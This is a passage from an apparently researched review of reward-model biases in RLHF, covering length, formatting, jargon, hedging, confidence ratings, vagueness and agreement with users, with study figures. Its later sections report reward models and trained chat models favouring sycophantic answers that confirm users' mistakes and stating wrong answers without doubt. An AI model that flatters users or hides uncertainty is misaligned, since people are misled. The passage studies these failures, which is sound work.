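Those results come from finished reward models whose developers made many choices in building them. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models of their own, one from Qwen2.5 7B and one from Gemma 2 9B. They trained both in the ordinary way on 30,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, at first without trying to control length.

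They then split the held-out comparisons by which answer was longer. When people had preferred the longer answer, both reward models agreed with them about 81% of the time. When people had preferred the shorter one, agreement fell to 57% for the Qwen version and 48% for the Gemma version, which is no better than guessing. People chose the longer answer in 58% of these comparisons. The accuracies imply that the Qwen version chose it in about 65% and the Gemma version in about 69%. Ordinary training had therefore produced scores that exaggerated the annotators' preference for longer answers, even before best-of-n selection could amplify it further.

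Zhao and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the score from the number of tokens alone. The resulting curve, which covers answers of up to about 300 tokens, rises almost in a straight line until about 100 tokens, then becomes much flatter and dips slightly in places.

If other reward models behave similarly, length matters most when choosing between a one-line reply and a full paragraph, and much less when all the candidates run to several hundred tokens. The sleep advice from the opening example could score much higher if it grew beyond one sentence, but only slightly higher if it then doubled in length. Zhao and colleagues trained their reward models on fairly short dialogue answers, so the curve may bend at a different length in reward models trained on today's longer ones. The curve also pools answers to different prompts.

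### When length carries information

The small network's only input is the token count, so its curve includes the effects of everything that usually comes with length. A 15-token reply to a how-to question tends to leave out something the user needs, and a good judge would also score it lower. So some or all of the rise up to 100 tokens could be deserved.

Hu and colleagues (2025) take this objection furthest. According to Fein and colleagues' summary, they argue that a spurious correlation is a poor explanation of the preference for length, and that it is better to separate how desirable an answer is from how much information it contains. On this view, a judge who favors longer answers is often responding to their content. Zhao and colleagues concede something similar about their own work, noting that people often rate thorough explanations above brief, vague ones, that some users explicitly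 ask for detail, and that the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by rewriting answers to add only length, which is hard to do. In the example they print, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol. Some of that is padding, but the 30-minute minimum tells readers how much to exercise. If a reward model scored the longer version higher, the score might reflect that added information.

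The human votes are the best evidence against this. People read the same pairs, including any information the rewriting had added, and still chose the shorter version about two times in three. In Anthropic's data, where the differences in length arose naturally, people chose the longer answer 58% of the time. Both results make sense if natural length is a weak sign of a fuller answer and length added on request isn't. A reward model that learned to prefer naturally longer answers, and applied that preference to answers lengthened on request, would behave much like the four in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study.

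Candidates for best-of-n selection vary naturally in length, so some preference for the longer ones may be justified. Fein and colleagues didn't collect careful readers' choices from the same 64 candidates, so their results don't show whether Skywork-Llama's +0.134 on chat prompts is too high.

Among the five reward models, those that pick the better answer more often on RewardBench 2 give scores that correlate less with length. Skywork-Llama has the highest accuracy (89.4%) and the lowest correlation, followed in order by Skywork-Qwen-8B (85.4%), AllenAI (79.8%), Skywork-Qwen-0.6B (69.8%) and DeBERTa (26.4%). If longer answers scored higher mainly because they were better, the most accurate models should show at least as strong a correlation as the others. The pattern suggests that much of DeBERTa's correlation of 0.611, and some of the 0.465 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, is error, though five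 models that also differ in size and training are limited evidence.

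## Which formatting and wording do reward models pick?

Bold type is easier to isolate than length because removing it leaves every word of an answer in place. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used this kind of edit to test six features: bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links, and affirmative openings such as "Sure". They took answers that seven open chat models had written to real users' prompts, selected those with a given feature, and removed it, which gave 200 pairs per feature. They then counted how often each judge scored the original higher.

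### Bold, lists, emojis and links

Three of the judges are reward models, all built on Llama 3 8B, that give each answer a single score. The table shows the share of pairs in which each model gave the higher score to the version with the feature.

| Feature | FsfairX | ArmoRM | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 95.5% | 98% | 77.5% |
| List | 68.5% | 50.5% | 84% |
| Link | 64.5% | 27% | 62% |
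| Affirmative opening | 59.5% | 28.5% | 30.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 28.5% | 34.5% | 38% |
| Emoji | 15% | 55% | 28% |

With 200 pairs, sampling error can move a figure by up to about seven points. Bold is the only feature that all three reward models clearly favor, and exclamation marks are the only one that all three penalize. The models disagree on the rest. Zhang and colleagues mostly count only rates above 50% as bias, so they describe FsfairX as unbiased on emojis, though it scored the version without emojis higher in 85% of pairs. Penalties also change what ends up in a dataset. ArmoRM scored the version with links higher in only 27% of pairs, which should make links rarer, just as a rate of 73% would make them more common.

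GPT-4 Turbo, tested as a judge, favored all six features, at rates from just over 70% for lists to about 90% for bold. A developer who replaces a reward model with a general chat model may therefore get more emojis, whereas FsfairX would have led to fewer.

These rates show how consistently a reward model favors a feature, but not how strongly. If two answers differ only in bold type, even a bonus for bold that is too small to affect the choice among real candidates will decide the comparison every time. FsfairX's training data suggest that some of its preferences could be this slight. Exclamation marks appear in 15.4% of the preferred answers there and 15.9% of the rejected ones, yet FsfairX penalized them in more than 70% of the test pairs.

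The test also lacks readers' votes on the same pairs. Zhang and colleagues' figures on human choices, from about 50,000 public comparisons of chat models, can't replace those votes. The answers people preferred had more bold text, lists and exclamation marks than the rejected ones, but they were also 20% longer, and a longer answer has more room for all three.

### How little data it takes

To test how easily a reward model learns such a preference, Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 comparisons in UltraFeedback, a public dataset labelled by GPT-4. They removed every comparison that contained bold text or a list and trained a reward model on the rest. It favored bold in 57.5% of the test pairs and lists in 51%. They then added a small number of comparisons in which the two answers differed only in whether they used bold or a list, and the answer with that formatting was labelled better.

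| Share of added comparisons | Bold wins | List wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

If these are shares of the original 71,600 comparisons, they come to about 100, 250, 500 and 1,000. In that case, about 100 examples were enough to turn indifference to lists into a 71.5% preference.

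The setup makes this bias easier to learn than it would be in ordinary data. The two answers in each added comparison differ only in the feature, so the reward model can lower its loss on that comparison only by responding to the feature. The deletions also removed every comparison in which a poor answer with a list lost to a good answer without one. Ordinary data contain many such comparisons, which should weaken the bias.

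The preference for bold and lists doesn't seem much weaker when reward models are trained on ordinary data. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on unmodified UltraFeedback, it favored bold in 89% of pairs and lists in 92.5%, higher rates than most of the deliberately biased versions reached. The injection experiment shows that a small contaminated batch is enough to create a preference, but this result is more relevant to everyday practice because the training data was not deliberately biased.

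### From scores to selections

Zhang and colleagues also ran best-of-n selection. They sampled answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct, had four of their reward models pick the winners, and counted how many winners contained bold text or a list. The shares with bold text and with lists both rose with n under all four reward models, including the one trained on the cleaned data. Under the reward model trained on added examples of both features, the share of winners with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

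These are direct counts of selected answers, which few studies provide. The increases of nine and seven points are modest for a reward model that favored bold in 83% of the test pairs and lists in 80%. Candidates also differ in content, so a better answer without bold can outscore a worse one with it. The teacher's habits probably limit the effect too. If Llama used bold in every candidate for 30% of prompts and in none for 40%, for example, selection could affect whether the chosen answer had bold only for the remaining 30%. No readers chose from the same candidates, so it is unknown how much of either increase is an artifact.

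The preferences had larger effects when Zhang and colleagues used the scores for preference training. They started with a version of Llama 3 8B that used bold text in only 0.37% of its answers and lists in 27%. Their main method was direct preference optimization (DPO). For each prompt, they sampled five answers and trained the model to make the top-scored one more probable relative to the lowest-scored one. One pass over 60,000 prompts raised bold to 4.2% and lists to 44.8%. When they split the same prompts into three rounds, with fresh samples from the updated model each time, bold rose to 26.9% and lists to 55.6%.

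If 0.37% of responses contain bold text, fewer than 2% of sets of five would include any, so there was very little bold text to select in the first round. Later rounds had more because the model had begun to use bold. These figures come from trained models, but not from distillation, which lacks DPO's push away from the losing answer and may change a model less.

### A shared taste and a mismatch

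In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, the four reward models scored the more structured version higher 89.5% of the time. Human voters favored it about as often, so the high rate does not by itself show a severe bias. The reward models and the human majority disagreed on only about 15% of pairs.

Reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. The models and people disagreed on more than half of the jargon pairs. In one printed example, a plain remark about blood pressure and body weight is reworded with "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

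If a reward model and people each picked the structured version in 89.5% of pairs without regard to the content, they would disagree on about 19% of pairs. The observed rate of 15% is only slightly lower. It therefore comes mostly from reward models and people both liking structure in general, and is little evidence of whether reward models recognize the questions for which a list is a poor choice. For jargon, unrelated choices would produce a disagreement rate of about 49%, so the reward models' choices matched people's no better than chance.

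The voters agreed somewhat more often on structure and jargon than on length. The agreement rates imply that all three chose the same way on about 40 of 95 pairs for structure and 29 of 91 for jargon, compared with 14 of 89 for length. The instruction that the appendix gives for producing the less structured version is the one for removing flattery. This is presumably a copying mistake, since many pairs would hardly have differed in structure if that instruction had been used.

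On this evidence, reward models and human readers largely share a preference for lists. If best-of-n selection fills a dataset with lists, readers comparing answers one pair at a time may well approve. They might feel differently about a chat model that answers everything with a list. The questions were also all single sentences, most of which suited a list.

Reward models pick the jargon-heavy version 47.5% of the time, which is close to neutral, so their selections shouldn't make jargon much more common than it already is in the teacher's responses. Readers' choices would have made it rarer. The reward models therefore probably fail to remove something readers dislike, rather than introduce a style artifact. Either problem can produce a high rate of disagreement with readers, so the direction of the reward models' preference also matters.

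### What the training data taught

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one answer was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one answer used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

A mild, fixed preference for structure is a simpler explanation for the rise from 65.5% in the data to 89.5% in the scores than the paper's suggestion that reward models exaggerate small imbalances. Natural answers also differ in accuracy, detail and much else, and these differences often outweigh the layout. The rewritten pairs were meant to differ in little but structure, so the same mild preference decides more of them. If the other differences follow a normal distribution, one fixed bonus for structure would produce both figures if those differences were about a third as large in the rewritten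 pairs. People's own preference for structure was also stronger in the rewritten pairs than in the training data, as this explanation predicts.

Jargon showed the opposite pattern, with people slightly favoring it in the training data but clearly rejecting it in the rewritten pairs. Perhaps technical terms in natural answers often come from writers who know the subject, and annotators reward the knowledge. A reward model trained only on which answer won can't learn that the terms themselves put readers off. The same may be true of length.

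### A plain right answer against a decorated wrong one

A shared preference can still do harm if it outweighs accuracy. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for this. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, both right and wrong, so that a reward model couldn't succeed just by recognizing a stronger model's writing. For chat questions, the researchers got GPT-4o to insert factual errors and had people check that the errors were there. Each answer comes in three styles: short and plain, detailed and plain, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, bold, lists).

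Every right answer is then paired with every wrong one, which gives nine combinations of style. "Normal" accuracy is the average over the three combinations in which both answers have the same style. "Easy" accuracy covers the three in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, and "hard" accuracy covers the three in which the wrong answer does.

In one illustration, a reward model gave 4.48 to a short answer that correctly says Schrödinger's cat is about quantum superposition, and 4.47 to one that says "entanglement" instead of "superposition". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer, with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

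The best overall performer in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. Random guessing would score 50%. These figures are averages over chat, math, code and safety prompts, and the hard average was lowered by scores of 28.4% on math and 30.7% on code. The model also got a quarter of the normal comparisons wrong, where style gave no advantage, so style probably doesn't explain all of its errors on the hard ones.

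More recent figures are little better. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) ran the benchmark on three reward models in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which they describe as the leader on the original RewardBench in December 2025, scored 52.4% on hard comparisons. FsfairX scored 49.8%, and a 2-billion-parameter model called GRM scored 45.7%. Liu and colleagues had reported 43.3% for FsfairX, so scores for the same reward model can differ by 6.5 points between papers. The 2026 comparison doesn't include the Skywork-Reward-V2 models that did well on RewardBench 2.

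The hard score reflects formatting bias less than its description suggests. In the chat portion, the short right answers average 40 tokens, while the detailed wrong answers average 406 in plain text and 489 with Markdown. Two of the three hard combinations therefore compare a short right answer with a wrong one that is, on average, at least ten times as long. Only the third, which compares a detailed right answer in plain text with a detailed wrong answer in Markdown, mainly tests formatting, and the wrong answer is still longer on average.

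Shinoda and colleagues' results also suggest that length affects the scores more than formatting does. They estimated the effect of length on the scores and subtracted it, without adjusting for formatting. FsfairX's hard accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1%, and its easy accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6%. If headings and bold type had caused most of the bias, adjusting for length alone should not have reversed the pattern so completely. However, length and formatting rise together in this benchmark, so the correction may remove some of the effect of both.

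The hard setting is close to a worst case for best-of-n, because eight answers from one teacher to the same question seldom range from 40 to 489 tokens. Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that accuracy in the hard setting matters for training. They compared four chat models, each trained by reinforcement learning with a different reward model. When the reward model had higher hard accuracy on chat, the chat model's benchmark score held up better after controlling for length and Markdown. However, four models is a small sample, and the reward models also differed in their preference data.

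### Writing that resembles a particular model

Formatting is easy to count. A model's habitual phrasing is harder to pin down, and Fein and colleagues measured it indirectly, through probability. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and text in its own manner tends to get a high one. Common phrases get a high probability from every model, though, so they compared each model with a panel of others. For a language model $m$, let $s_m(y \mid x)$ be the logarithm of the probability it gives to answer $y$, divided by the answer's size in bytes. The panel-relative likelihood is

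$$\Delta s_m(x, y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x).$$

The score is high when the answer is more likely under $m$ than it typically is under the other models. An answer full of phrases typical of Qwen should score high for Qwen and low for Llama.

Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers that 24 language models had written to real users' prompts and calculated each answer's panel-relative likelihood under ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They then correlated these likelihoods with the scores given by the five reward models from their length tests. The correlations averaged between 0.08 and 0.12 in magnitude, depending on the reward model, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, some positive and some negative. Based on the squared correlations, a model's style was associated with roughly 1% of the variation in score ranks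 on average and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases. The newer reward models were no less sensitive to style than the old DeBERTa one.

Such a correlation could reflect quality, since an answer may be good if a strong model assigns it a higher probability than weaker models do. The correlations remained when Fein and colleagues restricted the panel to newer models or removed the models with the strongest positive correlations, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The calculation also pools answers to different prompts, so part of the correlation may come from differences between prompts, which don't affect best-of-n.

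This matters most to a developer whose teacher and reward model come from the same family, such as a Llama teacher and a reward model trained from Llama. Fein and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models ranked answers from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average. With a single teacher, a bonus for the whole family would not affect selection, because every candidate would get it. Variation among the candidates could still matter. If the scores favor the most typical Llama phrasing, the selected answers would be more uniform than the teacher's ordinary output. If the reward score and the panel-relative likelihood had a within-prompt correlation of 0.1, best-of-16 selection would shift that likelihood by about 0.18 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.3 would shift it by about 0.53.

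If the candidates come from several teachers, a family bonus could instead determine which teacher's answers fill the dataset, even where another teacher wrote better ones. Fein and colleagues' test measured scores but didn't use them to select answers, so both effects are possibilities to check.

### Polished wording

All of these studies tested features researchers had named in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a language model to propose its own explanations of why one answer outscored another. It tested each proposal by adding the supposed feature to the lower-scored answer, which should raise that answer's score, and by removing it from the higher-scored answer, which should lower that answer's score. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, between 43% and 45% of the trained explainers' proposals passed both tests.

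They identified six habits that might raise an answer's score without improving the answer, based on 50 pairs of answers scored by that reward model. One, which they call "polished prestige style", is using more formal or technical wording for the same content. In their example, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". Three others are restating the user's details before answering, mentioning adjacent topics nobody asked about, and padding. The last two, firmer wording and precise-sounding uncertainty ranges, affect how confident an answer sounds.

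The polished sentence is close to jargon, which readers in Bharadwaj et al.'s study mostly rejected. But the reward models in that study were nearly neutral on jargon, so the preference for polish may be particular to RM-Mistral-7B. That model also did poorly on RM-Bench in 2024, scoring 88.6% on easy comparisons and 34.9% on hard ones, so it was already unusually susceptible to style. He et al. also found that it favors answers that address the request plainly, which is hard to reconcile with a preference for padding. Presumably it rewards plainness in some answers and padding in others.

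He and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.5, to help decide which habits were superficial, so the list still lacks readers' judgments for comparison. For example, restating the context might help a user who asks about accuracy by reminding them that the previous figure was 68%.

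## Do reward models favor hedged answers or confident ones?

Suppose a user asks how long before bed to stop drinking coffee. The answer "I'm not entirely sure, but I think six hours is enough" is hedged, because its wording expresses uncertainty about a specific claim. The answer "Six hours is enough. Confidence: 4 out of 10" states the same claim plainly and adds a confidence rating. The answer "Caffeine can affect many aspects of sleep, so timing matters" expresses no doubt, but it is vague because it doesn't give a number of hours.

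Hedges and low confidence ratings usually lower an answer's score, at least in tests with short or artificial answers. Vagueness, which might also pass for caution, lowers the score less than readers think it should.

### A hedge in front of a short answer

Fein and colleagues tested hedging on the five reward models from their length tests. They used four question sets covering school math, academic subjects (MMLU), mixed reasoning tasks (BigBench), and questions paired with plausible wrong answers (PlausibleQA). The reward models scored right and wrong answers in both a direct version ("The answer is X") and a hedged version ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X").

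For a reward model that can do the task, they argue that the scores should follow the order

$$r(\text{right}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong}).$$

The last step matters most for a chat model's training data. When a wrong answer is hedged, the reader at least has a reason to check it.

The table shows results averaged over the four question sets. The accuracy for direct answers is the accuracy for hedged answers plus the reported penalty.

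| Reward model | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong | Direct right beats direct wrong | Hedged right beats direct wrong | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 50% | 40% | 9.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 75% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 73% | 46% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 76% | 53% | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 59% | 28% | 30.6 |

On average, all five reward models score a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, when they should do the reverse. The only exception among the 20 combinations of reward model and question set is AllenAI on PlausibleQA, where the hedged wrong answer scored higher 62.6% of the time. Three of the five models also score a direct wrong answer above a hedged right one more often than not.

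Fein and colleagues write that accuracy falls by 22.6% on average, but this figure is the mean of the five penalties in their table, which are in percentage points. The reward models' accuracy falls from about 66% to about 44%, a relative drop of about a third.

A preference for direct answers would do less harm if it disappeared on questions the reward model gets wrong. Fein and colleagues tested whether it does by comparing scores for direct and hedged versions of the same right answer. On school math, Skywork-Llama scored the direct version higher every time, whether or not it had ranked the right answer above the wrong one. On MMLU, it did so 99.7% of the time when its ranking was right and 98.6% when it was wrong, so its penalty for hedging depends very little on whether it ranks the answers correctly. On PlausibleQA, by contrast, the AllenAI model favored the direct version in 84.6%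 of cases when its ranking was right and only 23.5% when it was wrong, which is roughly what a good reward model would do.

The hedge also makes the answer seven words longer, but length is unlikely to explain the penalty. DeBERTa strongly favors longer text and still scored the hedged versions lower, although its bias toward length may be why its penalty for hedging is the smallest.

If the score gaps between right and wrong answers are roughly normal, Skywork-Llama's fall from 73% to 46% implies that hedging lowers an answer's score by about one standard deviation of individual answers' scores. If 20% of candidates were hedged and each lost that much, best-of-8 selection would produce a dataset in which about 5% of answers were hedged.

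This estimate is probably too high for ordinary chat, where a hedge is a small part of several paragraphs rather than more than half of a one-line answer. A real teacher may also hedge mostly when it is wrong, in which case dropping the hedged candidates will remove some errors too. The harm is clearest when the teacher can't answer the question. If all eight candidates are wrong and two of them admit doubt, the highest-scoring one will tend to be among the other six, and the student will learn to state a falsehood without hedging.

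### Ratings attached to an answer

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied numerical confidence ratings. They took pairs of better and worse answers from the original RewardBench, added an instruction to the prompt asking for a rating from 0 to 10, and put a line such as "Confidence: 2" at the end of each answer. Low ratings were random whole numbers from 0 to 3, and high ones from 7 to 10. Some of the prompts are ordinary chat, such as a question on how to detail a car.

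They tested ArmoRM, one of the reward models from the formatting tests, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a chat model trained with DPO whose answer probabilities can serve as scores. When two copies of the same answer differed only in the rating, both systems consistently favored the copy with the high rating, for both the better and the worse answers. When the better answer had the low rating and the worse answer had the high one, the worse answer won substantially more often than it did without ratings.

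Preference data rarely include answers with confidence ratings, as Leng and colleagues note, so these reward models were scoring something that hardly appeared in their training data. Part of the effect might also come from a bias toward particular numbers. Fein and colleagues found this bias in some reward models, so they used the words "low", "medium" and "high" in their own version of the test.

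For each question, their test checks whether the reward model scores the right answer highest among the options, and which of the three ratings gives that answer its highest score. A reward model that favors high confidence only where it can tell right from wrong would show a strong correlation between the two. The correlations were all weak, at 0.350 for Skywork-Llama, 0.271 for AllenAI, 0.182 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, 0.068 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B and 0.001 for DeBERTa. A correlation near zero doesn't prove a preference for high ratings, though, because a reward model that chose among the ratings at random would also produce one.

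Leng and colleagues also trained chat models by reinforcement learning against an uncorrected reward model, which gives some evidence about what such a preference does. In one run with Llama 3 8B, none of the 20,480 prompts asked for a confidence rating, while in another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did. They then measured calibration error, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy, on six question sets with two styles of prompt each.

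Compared with the starting model, calibration error fell in nine of the 12 tests after the run without ratings and rose in nine of the 12 after the run with ratings. (The paper's summary is that ordinary training worsened calibration, but its Llama figures mostly show the opposite.) After the run with ratings, the model got 10.5% of the school math problems right when it had to answer without showing its work. Its calibration error there was 89.5%, exactly what 100% confidence in every answer would produce.

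Training amplified the preference for high confidence scores most clearly when the answers being evaluated contained such scores. Few everyday chat answers end with a confidence score, so this bias probably matters less for a distilled chat dataset than the penalty on hedging.

### Answers that commit to little

Of the three features, readers have directly judged only vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues define it as making broad statements that touch on many aspects of a question instead of giving concrete information. They contrast the vague answer "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being" with the specific explanation that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes.

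The four reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs, which is worse than chance. They chose the vague version considerably more often than people did. Three chat models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also favored vague answers much more than people did, so replacing the reward model with a chat model may not help.

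The human votes in this comparison are less neutral than those for length or jargon, because the researchers who voted could probably recognize the deliberately vague version. They also chose research questions because these need precise, detailed answers. Someone asking for general encouragement to exercise might mind the vague sentence much less.

The disagreement rate doesn't show whether the reward models chose the vague version in more than half of the pairs. If they did, selection would make vague answers more common. If not, selection would fail to remove vagueness that readers dislike, as it does with jargon.

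Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may go unpenalized in the training data because they are harder to prove false. An annotator can mark down an answer that gives the wrong number of hours, but has nothing to correct in "timing matters". This is plausible but untested, and would also explain why hedged answers do worse, since they still make a claim that can be wrong and draw attention to that possibility.

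The three sets of results suggest that selecting data with these reward models should remove explicit doubt but keep vague answers. A student model trained on that data would sound confident without necessarily being more informative. This prediction combines results from different reward models, because none of these studies measured both hedging and vagueness in the same one.

### Hedging in open chat

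Most tests of hedging use short factual questions, where the hedge applies to a single checkable claim. Hedges in advice are more often words like "usually" or "may", spread over several sentences. A reward model that penalizes "I'm not entirely sure" might not penalize those words.

Puri and Prakash (2026) provide a small piece of evidence on this question in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, a study of how fine-tuning can make a reward model favor harmful advice. They had a language model write 799 pairs of answers to requests for advice on health, money, careers and similar subjects, with one sound and one harmful answer in each pair. Before any fine-tuning, they scored the pairs with the reward model that Fein and colleagues call Skywork-Llama and counted the hedge words in each answer.

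The correlation between the score gap and the difference in hedge words was 0.07, which is barely distinguishable from zero with 799 pairs. If anything, answers with more hedge words scored very slightly higher. The same reward model had almost always given lower scores to answers that explicitly admitted doubt.

Harm decided the outcome in these pairs, so they were not a clean test of hedging. The reward model scored the sound answer higher in all 799 pairs, by about 37 points on average. Differences that large could hide a modest penalty for hedging. A preference for length could also hide some of it, because longer answers have more room for hedge words.

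A separate set of 1,000 medical pairs avoids the problem of harm because both answers are sound and one is politer. The politer answers have 37% more hedge words, are 29% longer, and tend to be less specific. In the printed example, about headaches at work, the plainer answer mentions caffeine withdrawal and eye strain as possible causes, while the politer one omits both and wishes the user relief.

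The unmodified reward model slightly favored the more specific, less hedged answer. It scored the politer answer higher in 40% of these pairs, and the average gap was only about one point. Greater length and politeness may have offset part of a larger penalty for vagueness and hedging, so the 40% can't be attributed to either alone. Still, the vaguer, more hedged answers scored only slightly lower, which fits the prediction about vagueness better than the one about doubt.

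None of these studies used a reward model to select answers and then counted the hedges in the selected ones. A limited search found no best-of-n results on hedging in open chat, and it did not separately cover safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor. Puri and Prakash's advice pairs can't fill that gap because their instructions for the sound answers discourage "see a doctor" as a default, so that a referral wouldn't reveal which answer was sound.

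## Do reward models pick answers that agree with the user?

On factual questions, open reward models more often than not score a correction above an answer that agrees with the user's mistake, but they favor the agreeing answer on a large minority of prompts. Best-of-n selection then makes agreement more common. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." Muscle can't turn into fat, so a chat model that confirms the guess is being sycophantic, which means agreeing with a user's stated or implied view when accuracy or judgment calls for disagreement.

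### Agreeing answers against corrections

The muscle question comes from Shapira and colleagues' tests of their theory. They used trivia questions, questions built around common misconceptions, and some multiple-choice algebra. In some prompts the user suggests an answer. In others the model has already answered and the user objects, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

For each prompt, a chat model generated 128 answers. Half were written under a hidden instruction to support the user's stance and never correct it, and half under an instruction to put accuracy first and say so if the user was wrong. Three open reward models then scored the answers: a DeBERTa model with about 0.4 billion parameters, an OpenLLaMA model with 3 billion, and Beaver with 7 billion. All three were trained on human comparisons, not on labels written by another AI.

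The agreeing answers had a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models despite their different sizes.

Some of the preference for agreeing answers may be a preference for their style. The instruction for writing them forbids any hint that the user could be mistaken, so they should contain little hedging, and other reward models penalize explicit doubt heavily. Length may instead favor the corrections. In the printed pair for the muscle question, the correction has 44 words and the agreeing answer has 33. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge the problem of style but did not control for length or tone.

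The prompts also vary more than the description suggests. In one listed template, the user suggests the correct answer, and in one printed example, the user asks for the model's favorite color and proposes blue. Agreement deserves a high score when the user is right, so if the 30 to 40% includes such prompts, the figure for real mistakes could be somewhat lower.

### From scores to selections

Shapira and colleagues then split the prompts by whether answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score. For each prompt, they sampled ordinary answers from a different model, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, and kept the top-scored one. The more answers they sampled, the more often the top-scored one agreed with the user on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and the less often it did on the rest.

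The covariance identity makes this kind of split unsurprising when the average scores and the winners come from the same candidates. Here the averages came from answers that another model wrote on request, and they still predicted the direction for ordinary candidates. The 30 to 40% is therefore less likely to be only a product of the hidden instructions. The experiment measures selections on factual questions, and no student model was trained on the selected answers.

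Over the full set of prompts, the same Llama agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before it. This is consistent with the finding that corrections usually score higher. The trained version was an existing public model, so it may have learned from different scores, and reinforcement learning responds to the size of score gaps as well as their order.

An older experiment also found that selection can increase or decrease agreement with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran best-of-n selection with the proprietary reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. For each of a set of common misconceptions, they drew 4,096 answers from an earlier Claude model prompted to be sycophantic. Selection reduced sycophancy, but it did so more when they told the same reward model that the user wanted the truth.

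On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model's top pick from all 4,096 candidates was sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an idealized scorer that prefers truthful answers. If the idealized scorer picks a sycophantic answer only when no candidate is truthful, then the reward model ranked a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one for about half of these misconceptions.

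The misconception test measures only one kind of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues report in their summary of the work that best-of-n selection with a single reward model increased feedback sycophancy but decreased other forms. In feedback sycophancy, a model's verdict on a text depends on whether the user claims to like it.

### Right and wrong suggestions

Fein and colleagues tested the five reward models from their work on length and hedging. For each model, they kept only the questions where it scored the right answer highest when the user made no suggestion. They then added a right or wrong suggestion to the user's message and recorded how often the model favored the answer that agreed with the suggestion. The last column below averages the rates for right and wrong suggestions.

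| Reward model | Agrees with wrong suggestion | Agrees with right suggestion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 62% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% | 79% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% | 64% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% | 60% |

Because of the filter, a reward model that ignored the user would have 0% in the first column of figures (wrong suggestions) and 100% in the second (right suggestions). One that always sided with the user would have 100% in both. Only the rate of agreement with wrong suggestions therefore distinguishes a good reward model from a completely sycophantic one, since both would agree with right suggestions at a high rate.

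Results on wrong suggestions also need to be compared with results on right ones. DeBERTa and the AllenAI model do about equally badly on wrong suggestions, but for different reasons. DeBERTa agrees with about 60% of suggestions whether they are right or wrong, even though it could answer all these questions correctly without a suggestion. Adding one seems to stop it from telling right answers from wrong ones. The AllenAI model accepts almost every right suggestion and more than half of the wrong ones, so it does favor answers that agree with the user.

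The average of the two rates shows that lean. It would be 50% for a reward model that ignored suggestions or one that made random errors equally often in both conditions. All five models are above 50%, four of them by 10 to 14 points and the AllenAI model by 29.

Fein and colleagues' DeBERTa result is hard to reconcile with that of Shapira and colleagues, who tested what appears to be the same type of model. Theirs scored agreement higher on only 30 to 40% of prompts, even though they didn't filter out questions it couldn't answer. The results may differ because Fein and colleagues had the model choose among the options in existing question sets, while Shapira and colleagues' corrections explain why the user is wrong, which gives a reward model more information to judge by. Those corrections are probably closer to what a chat model would write.

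### How raters' preferences could reach the scores

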